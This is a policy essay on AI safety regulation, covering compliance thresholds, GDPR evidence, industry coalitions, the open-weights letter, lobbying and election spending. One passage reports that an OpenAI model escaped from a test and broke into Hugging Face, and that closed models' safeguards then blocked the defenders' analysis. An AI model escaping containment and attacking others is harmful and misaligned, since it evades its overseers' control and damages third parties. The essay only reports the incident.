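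Suppose a safety rule applies once a firm's revenue reaches $500 million, and complying costs $10 million. A firm with revenue of $499 million that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar would need about $50 million more revenue to recover that cost, so it would rather stay below the threshold than end up between $500 million and roughly $550 million. A start-up growing by 50% a year would pass through that range in about three months and would probably ignore the threshold. One growing by 5% a year would take two years, and might hold back sales or sell itself to a much larger firm that already employs people to deal with the rule. Legislators could make the increase in costs less abrupt by phasing the duties in.

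### The European experience with data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, let economists measure effects like these. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked which technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. The vendor market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share.

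Most of this increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. The reversal suggests that a rise in concentration around the time a law takes effect is weak evidence of a permanent advantage for established firms.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after GDPR took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run. Much of this loss comes from apps that nobody launched. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will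 succeed, so halving the number of attempts also removes some future successes. But GDPR applied to nearly every app at once, so the estimates depend heavily on timing and on the model. They also leave out any gains in privacy.

Applying these percentages to AI safety laws would be a mistake. The GDPR covers firms of almost every size and restricts the use of personal data, which many of the affected businesses depended on. Frontier AI laws cover a handful of companies, and there aren't thousands of small frontier developers that they could drive out of the market.

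The way websites chose their vendors may apply better to AI. A website owner could get into trouble if a vendor misused data, so a well-known vendor looked safer. A bank buying an AI model might likewise prefer a developer that can show it an independent audit. A start-up that the law exempts from audits could then lose the sale unless it paid for one anyway.

### Which developers the thresholds cover

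The coverage thresholds decide which of the three firms in the example an AI law most resembles.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (operations) | Size test | Smaller developers above the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million annual revenue for the heavier duties | Some transparency and reporting duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | The same | Some transparency and reporting duties |
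| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | The same | Some transparency and reporting duties |
| EU AI Act | 10^23; 10^25 for systemic risk | None | Covered whatever their revenue |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Exempt |

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that the heavier American duties fall on only five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. New York's law does not cover firms that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that universities doing academic research are also exempt. A developer must include its affiliates' revenue when counting its own, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large group does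 not escape the heavier duties.

According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Replacing this test with a revenue test helps well-funded start-ups that train very large models but have sold little. This is good for competition, but such a start-up's model could be as dangerous as anyone else's. Anthropic's framework adds a spending test to cover these companies.

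A rough calculation shows how much the choice of compute threshold matters. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 cost about $140 million. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) says the leading models use roughly 10^27, which would cost about $1.4 billion. These amounts exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

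A compliance bill of $10 million therefore adds less than 1% to the cost of training a leading model. For new entrants at the frontier, chips are a far bigger obstacle than compliance. But the same bill would add about 70% to the cost of a model trained with 10^25 operations, which a start-up with $100 million in revenue could afford to train. At that level, the effect on start-ups depends almost entirely on whether the law also has a company-size test. The EU's law has none, so it is more exposed to this criticism than the American laws.

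The $10 million figure is not an estimate. Few published figures exist for the cost of duties on frontier developers, and the closest ones concern other rules. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI products, such as hiring software, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Writing a safety framework and a few reports probably costs a frontier developer more than that, but well under $10 million. Outside testing and security strong enough to resist foreign spies could cost much more.

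As Anthropic acknowledged when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, the law formalises what many frontier companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026, finds that across the states, modest measures that mirrored industry practice became law and the toughest ones failed. For companies that already had safety frameworks, the added cost of SB 53 (Δc in Salop and Scheffman's terms) was close to zero. The law raises costs only for rivals that pass $500 million in annual revenue without having built a framework, which gives the incumbents a small advantage over a small group of firms.

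As chips get cheaper, more developers will also be able to afford enough compute to cross a fixed threshold. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that more efficient training may make the threshold a poor guide to what a model can do. LawAI, a legal research group, advised California to use compute as a first filter and combine it with exemptions, tiered duties and capability tests.

### Testing before release

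The state laws mainly require disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

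Testing can delay a developer's launch as well as cost it money. Suppose approval takes three months. A company with $50 billion in revenue keeps selling its previous model while it waits. A developer waiting to launch its first product earns nothing, and if it spends $20 million a month, the wait costs it $60 million, six times the annual compliance bill in the example. Sacks has warned of such approval queues.

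The detailed framework that accompanied the essay (Anthropic, 2026) reduces this danger in two ways. Its duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute test and the size test, so the start-up in the example would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The framework also doesn't require a licence for each model. Developers would publish a system card with each major release and a risk report every six months, and an agency could act if these were missing, if the outside evaluation was inadequate, or if the findings showed a significant risk of catastrophe. One option would let the agency act only through the courts. The framework is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests.

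The supply of evaluators is a more serious worry. The framework concedes that a mature industry of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist, but would require every covered developer to engage one within six months of the law's enactment. If only a few organisations qualify, they may serve their largest clients first, leaving a company that has just crossed the threshold to wait. Anthropic suggests pooled funding and random assignment of evaluators, which would help, although their main purpose is to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

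Amodei's essay also gives some evidence of how testing rules go wrong. Amodei writes that Anthropic's own voluntary policy showed that a rigid list of requirements can miss some of the biggest risks, while requirements that matter very little take 95% of the compliance effort. Anthropic could rewrite its policy more easily than legislators could amend a law.

### Why open-weight developers have a different problem

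A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this to the copies that other people run, and users can remove the model's safeguards with some further training. A duty to monitor or recall a model is therefore easy for the first company to meet and impossible for the developer that publishes weights, however much revenue it has.

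Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could in extreme cases require a developer to restrict the use of models it has already released. The size test would exempt small open-weight developers, but large ones could comply only by never publishing the weights of a model that might later be subject to such an order. A threshold based on capability, like the one Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed, could cover small developers as well.

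In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Masnick also notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it would lose nothing directly from restrictions on them. Open-weight models are cheap substitutes for Anthropic's product, as margarine was for butter.

But open-weight models do pose a different risk. If one turns out to help people make biological weapons, nobody can take it back, so a legislator with no interest in Anthropic's profits might still want stricter rules for such models. A sensible rule would set a safety standard that developers can meet in more than one way, including by removing dangerous material from the training data and testing the model with its safeguards removed before publishing it. Legislators can also draft duties that open-weight developers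 are able to meet. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but its sponsors limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Current state laws are less of a problem because an open-weight developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents like any other developer.

### Sacks's charge and Amodei's reply

Sacks first accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" in October 2025, while working in the White House (Fortune, 2025). *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the argument resumed in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker repeated a rumour that Amodei expected Anthropic to become the only private company in the world. Anthropic called the rumour nonsense. Sacks again accused Anthropic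 of regulatory capture, by which he meant that it uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, and so eliminates start-ups and open models.

Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Amodei added that AI tends to concentrate power because larger models trained with more computing power work better, and that this has nothing to do with regulation. Sacks answered that a regulator would handicap the United States against China and would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues.

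Amodei's word "completely" is wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a transparency report about each model. The error is minor, because smaller developers' reports are short and the civil penalties that the California Legislature's analysis describes apply only to large developers. A company also has to spend roughly $140 million on a training run to become a frontier developer.

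The other half of the claim is weaker. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 formalises what the frontier companies already do, and if so, the law can hardly slow them down. It spares small competitors without giving them much of an advantage. Amodei's more recent proposals would burden the leaders more, especially the idea of limiting how fast the best models advance while others catch up. But a limit on all laboratories could offset part of that burden by saving them money, since each spends heavily on training because the others do.

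Sacks's charge doesn't fit the state laws, which put their main duties on several large rivals of Anthropic that can all afford them, and leave almost every start-up alone. It fits some possible federal laws better. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices leaked, and Sacks objected that it treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If compute were the only test, a $14 million training run would bring a start-up under the bill, and Sacks would be right. The size test from Anthropic's framework would exempt that start-up.

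The number of covered companies may eventually grow well beyond eight if the AI market keeps expanding and nobody raises the $500 million revenue threshold. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that grew as fast would pass the threshold within eight months, though it could probably afford the duties by then.

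Other critics attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and also attributes this to Anthropic's business interests. A bill can have both faults if it imposes paperwork on medium-sized firms and gives the government too little power over the largest.

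None of this establishes Anthropic's motives. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. That gives it a motive to exclude rivals, but a $500 million exemption is an odd way to do so. The evidence better fits Carney's (2026) criticism in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the industry has no need to capture these rules because it created them.

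*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on a system of approvals. Liability has an advantage for small firms, since a developer pays mainly when its product does harm. But a company worth $200 million can't pay for a $10 billion disaster, so liability would put less pressure on small developers than on large ones to prevent the worst accidents. If the law also required small developers to carry insurance, the premiums could become a barrier to entry.

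## Which AI companies have organised, and where they disagree

A few large AI developers organised before anyone else in the industry, as Olson's theory predicts. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, two years before the EU's duties began. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested that it might be the first true AI lobby. Other groups have formed since, often with some of the same members, and they want different rules.

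### What the members sell and what they want

| Group | Started | Members | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Shared safety practices and standards |
| AI Alliance | December 2023 | IBM, Meta and about 50 others at launch, including AMD, Intel and several universities | Open AI development |
| American Innovators Network | 2025 | Start-ups and investors, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Light rules for start-ups |
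| Nemotron Coalition | March 2026 | Nvidia and eight AI firms, including Mistral and Perplexity | A jointly built open model |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and more than 100 others | Open security tools, and no blanket restrictions on open models |

The Frontier Model Forum has the strictest entry requirements. According to its *Membership* criteria, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. It must also help fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

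Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, this definition changes as models improve, and a developer several months behind the leaders could meet it. Even so, only Amazon and Meta joined the founders, both in 2024.

The Forum pays for safety research and publishes technical papers. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to warn each other about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* also lists a May 2026 paper on incident reporting, which the American state laws require. The Forum is legally a business league and could lobby, but it says it does not. It does publish comments on public policy, however, and Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard,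 told Confino that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying.

The first step towards lock-in would be a standing body, with staff and a budget, that takes a single position on a specific bill on behalf of several developers. The Forum has both staff and a budget, but it doesn't campaign for or against bills. It is more likely to influence the law by shaping the industry consensus on best practice, which the state laws require large developers to take into account.

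Most of the other groups favour open models, and Nvidia organised several of these groups in 2026. It sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when good models are free, whoever made them. Members of the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia (2026) announced in March, train an open model on Nvidia's cloud service. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which followed in July.

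That month, an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead, which helped them examine more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. The episode gives the alliance a fair argument against banning open models, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells the chips to run them.

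Venture investors mostly side with Nvidia, because many of the start-ups they own build products on other companies' models and want those models to be cheap. The general technology trade associations are harder to assign to a side. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, founded in 1972) and TechNet (founded in 1997) also lobby on matters such as tax and privacy. Google and Meta disagree about AI safety but both belong to the CCIA, so any position it takes on the subject has to suit both. Olson expected such groups to decide slowly and have crowded agendas.

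Companies in the same group may not share a political aim, because rivals often cooperate on technical work while disagreeing about much else. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Cohere, a Canadian developer of open-weight models, joined a consortium on AI security in July 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reported. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which looks after shared software for AI agents, passed 300 members in October.

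### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports soon followed that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Four days later, on 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz.

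Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. Its signatories conceded that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They also defended distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

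None of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, although Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud business. McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, reported more than 50 signatories by the next day. Google and OpenAI, which do sell access to closed frontier models, signed over the same weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) later listed about 270, including Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

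A ban on Chinese models would have protected Google and OpenAI from cheap substitutes, so their signatures are evidence, though weak, that closed developers are not united in wanting to shut out open ones. Both companies release some open-weight models themselves, and signing a letter costs no money and commits a company to nothing. Spending money to defeat an actual ban would be better evidence. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) asked in its headline whether the support was genuine.

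Three days after the letter, Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies without stopping hostile governments or criminals. He called instead for keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also doubted that wide access to models would help defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing a defence takes years.

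The first two measures divide the companies by what they sell. Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales, and limits on distillation would slow developers that are catching up with Anthropic. Both sides have serious arguments about security, but each side's position also suits its business, so the dispute is weak evidence about anyone's sincerity.

### How much power the government should hold

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on more when the subject is testing. Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, their leaders each published a plan for regulating frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three wanted outsiders to test models before release, under one American-led system that covers only the most capable models. They disagreed about who should have the final word:

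- Amodei wants a federal agency, on the pattern of the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling a model.
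- Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

These differences affect how easily anyone could revise the rules later. Amodei's agency would answer to Congress, Hassabis's body would depend on money from the companies it supervises, and Altman's forum would need governments to agree with one another. Despite their differences, Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful" and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

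Meta is the main opponent among the large developers. In May 2026 the White House was preparing an order to set up voluntary vetting of new models. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, but Elon Musk, David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg persuaded Trump to back off (Fortune, *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, 2026). By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing their own standards body, and Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against that too (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). Zuckerberg said the same week that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to build safely (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, 2026).

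Zuckerberg's position also has a legal advantage. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, points out that plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals are making much the same argument as he does. Competitors that agree among themselves to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a reason to ask the government to organise it.

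Large companies that usually disagree over open weights took the same side in early August, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House and accepted a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The administration chose not to publish the framework, so outsiders could not see which models it covers or where its thresholds lie. Smaller laboratories objected, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

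### The employees who want a slower pace

Some of the pressure comes from people inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI systems could soon do most AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They also described a collective action problem, in which each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A week later, Gottheimer, a congressman who endorsed the document, put the number of signatories above 1,300 (*STATEMENT*, 2026).

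The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the statement easier to sign. Allwork.Space's *More than 1,100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026) reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement.

These employees are not a check on their employers, because company leaders backed the statement too. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A joint slowdown could save the leading companies billions of dollars in training costs, so a cynic could read the statement as a request for a legal cartel. But a slowdown could also give their rivals time to catch up, and many signatories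 own shares that would lose value. The signatories also did not speak for every company. Seven weeks after Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg distanced Meta from a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

### One coalition or several

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Open-weights letter | Open Secure AI Alliance |
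|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Did not sign | Not a partner |
| Google | Member | Signed | Not a partner |
| OpenAI | Member | Signed | Not a partner |
| Meta | Member | Signed | Not a partner |
| Microsoft | Member | Signed | Partner |
| Amazon | Member | Signed | Partner |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Signed | Partner |

The companies seem to have formed alliances on particular issues rather than one distributional coalition. Meta has the same record as Google and OpenAI in the table, but opposes them on the standards body. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the Forum of frontier developers and the alliance that promotes open alternatives.

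Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem likely to keep working together on testing. They are few enough to bargain directly, and the government has given them a common problem. During the summer, it imposed export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks, and it intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Companies that have been through this may prefer predictable tests, even demanding ones, to rules that officials improvise after each scare.

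The companies also share suppliers and investors. Most of them buy chips from Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties probably discourage open conflict, but they have not produced a common position. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), but it signed the letter that Anthropic refused to sign.

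The reasons to expect a split are at least as strong. Chinese open-weight models threaten companies that sell access to closed models. But they help cloud companies, which can rent out the computers to run them, and software companies, which can build on them for free. A ban on such models could therefore hurt some members of an AI coalition about as much as it helped others, and the coalition would have nothing to campaign for.

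This makes AI different from Olson's standard case, in which a few organised producers face unorganised consumers and future entrants. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and much of the venture capital industry would oppose a rule that favoured closed developers over open ones. They can afford to fight it, and the next section covers how much they have spent. The danger of locking in established companies is greater when a rule divides large companies from small ones, as the unpublished August framework did, because nobody with comparable resources speaks for the losers.

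### Whether today's leaders will last

Companies can defend an outdated rule only if they are still around and still rich when it becomes outdated. Some legal scholars think that AI's leaders will be, because AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split it into Q₁ and Q₂, this means that

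C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning fits this description because training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman developed the argument in 2024. They also expected popular models to collect more user data, improve and attract still more users. Their proposed remedies included regulating AI companies like utilities and building a public competitor.

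Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a high training cost matters only relative to the size of the market. If training a model costs F and each of Q units of use costs c, one firm can serve the market for F + cQ and two firms can serve it for 2F + cQ, so the second firm adds F to the total cost. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and more than $13 billion in annual revenue. The $8 billion left after running costs could pay for eight such training runs.

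However, competition among eight firms would push prices down, and a new developer has to pay for more than training runs. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose money, and attribute the losses mainly to research, development and growth. A newcomer at the frontier needs research too, so the barrier to entry is higher than the cost of one training run.

Their better argument is about companies that follow close behind the leaders. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months, so after t months the cost of matching a model is

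F × 2^(−t/8)

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $100 million to train. The formula predicts that a developer could have matched it 21 months later for about $16 million. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a better model, and reported a training cost of just over $5 million. Neither company's figure includes the cost of the research behind its model.

Followers also benefit because a model's performance rises slowly with computing power, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computers can build something nearly as good. User data also matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. Kimi K3, which appeared after Goldstein and Salib's essay, fits the essay's prediction well.

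The leaders have also changed places. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and looked set to monopolise the field, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, which put it ahead of OpenAI. A company that may lose its lead within a year has less reason to want rules that favour the leader.

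But a coalition can survive changes of rank among its members as long as its membership is stable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and all three were still at the frontier in 2026. Newcomers have come close to them without pushing any of them out. Any of the three could therefore lose the lead but is fairly likely to stay in the leading group, so a rule that protected the whole group could still appeal to all of them.

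Followers also depend on chips and distillation, which governments can restrict. Amodei argues that China can't build models more powerful than America's without American chips, and that distillation lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the frontier. If he is right, strict enough controls on both would slow the competition that Goldstein and Salib rely on. The controls might be justified on security grounds, but they would make the incumbents harder to displace.

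The longest-lasting incumbents may be chip and cloud companies rather than model developers. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument and accept that those markets look more concentrated. Nvidia's position in chips would allow it to defend a favourable rule for years, but it would oppose many of the rules that closed developers might want because it benefits from cheap, plentiful models.

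Utility regulation could also create the monopoly it was supposed to control, because the government may let one firm dominate and then regulate its prices and quality. Goldstein and Salib object that nobody can forecast which approach to AI will work best, so choosing a firm in advance would be a mistake. They also quote an economics textbook's warning, drawn from the history of the railways, that regulation often outlasts the monopoly that justified it.

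## What lobbying and election money have changed in AI law

American companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports of what they spend on it, so this part of their political spending is fairly easy to count. Most of the figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
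| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Nvidia | About $2.9 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

The Nvidia figure is an estimate. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 23% more than in the previous three months. That puts their April to June total at about $6.1 million, and subtracting what Anthropic and OpenAI spent leaves about $2.9 million for Nvidia. Meta's spending hardly changed. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September, again the most of any big technology company.

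Spending by the AI specialists is growing quickly. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the table between April and June, or about three for every five members of Congress. Across all clients, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

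These totals are weak evidence of how companies lobbied on AI safety rules. Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's safety online, privacy and energy. The filings list topics but not positions, so a company that wants a bill passed and one that wants it blocked can file identical reports. Anthropic, for example, disclosed lobbying on export controls. It could have been asking for tighter limits on the chips its Chinese rivals buy, a policy Amodei publicly supports, or asking the government to lift the controls that had just taken Anthropic's own models offline.

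The sums are also tiny relative to these companies' revenue. A year of lobbying at Anthropic's current rate would cost about 0.01% of its annual revenue, based on what it was earning in August. Olson's theory predicts that a firm with so much at stake will pay for lobbying by itself if it has to, and the large AI developers do pay for their own lobbying.

### Two rival election funds

The companies and their investors have put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to industry-linked super PACs and to groups that can hide their donors, ahead of the November 2026 congressional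 elections. The money paid for two opposing campaigns, though the Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, presents the whole sum as one operation.

Leading the Future, the larger one, announced commitments of more than $100 million at its launch in August 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, which in practice means opposing state laws such as California's and New York's.

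Public First Action supports AI safety laws. Anthropic gave it $40 million in two donations, the second in late July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. By September the group had spent little of it.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He is right that most of it is, but Anthropic gave $40 million to the other side. If the Center's total includes Anthropic's two donations, and the remaining $140 million all went to committees that oppose state AI laws, opponents had about $3.50 for every dollar on the other side. The true ratio could be lower, because some of the $140 million may have gone to groups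 with other aims.

The larger fund did not get the results it wanted in November. Its side's biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a rival group, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The losses may have had other causes, such as a bad night for Republicans in general. But the money was already attracting hostility from both parties before the vote, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described the committees changing their tactics in October because of it.

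### The campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act. When he ran for a Manhattan seat in Congress, both funds treated the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 as a test of their political strength.

A week before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores through a subsidiary. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had promised another $3.5 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the Assembly.

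The side that spent more lost, but it is hard to tell from one race, with large campaigns on both sides, how much either side's money mattered. Bores had other weaknesses, including a past job at Palantir, whose immigration enforcement work many Democrats dislike. (Bores says that work was the reason for leaving.) Lasher might have won without any help from the AI industry.

Governor Hochul had signed the final amendments to RAISE three months earlier, so beating Bores could not change that law. Bores thought the spending was meant to frighten other legislators by showing them that regulating AI brings millions of dollars in hostile advertising. The threat can work even if the advertising doesn't, because a cautious politician won't want to risk becoming a target.

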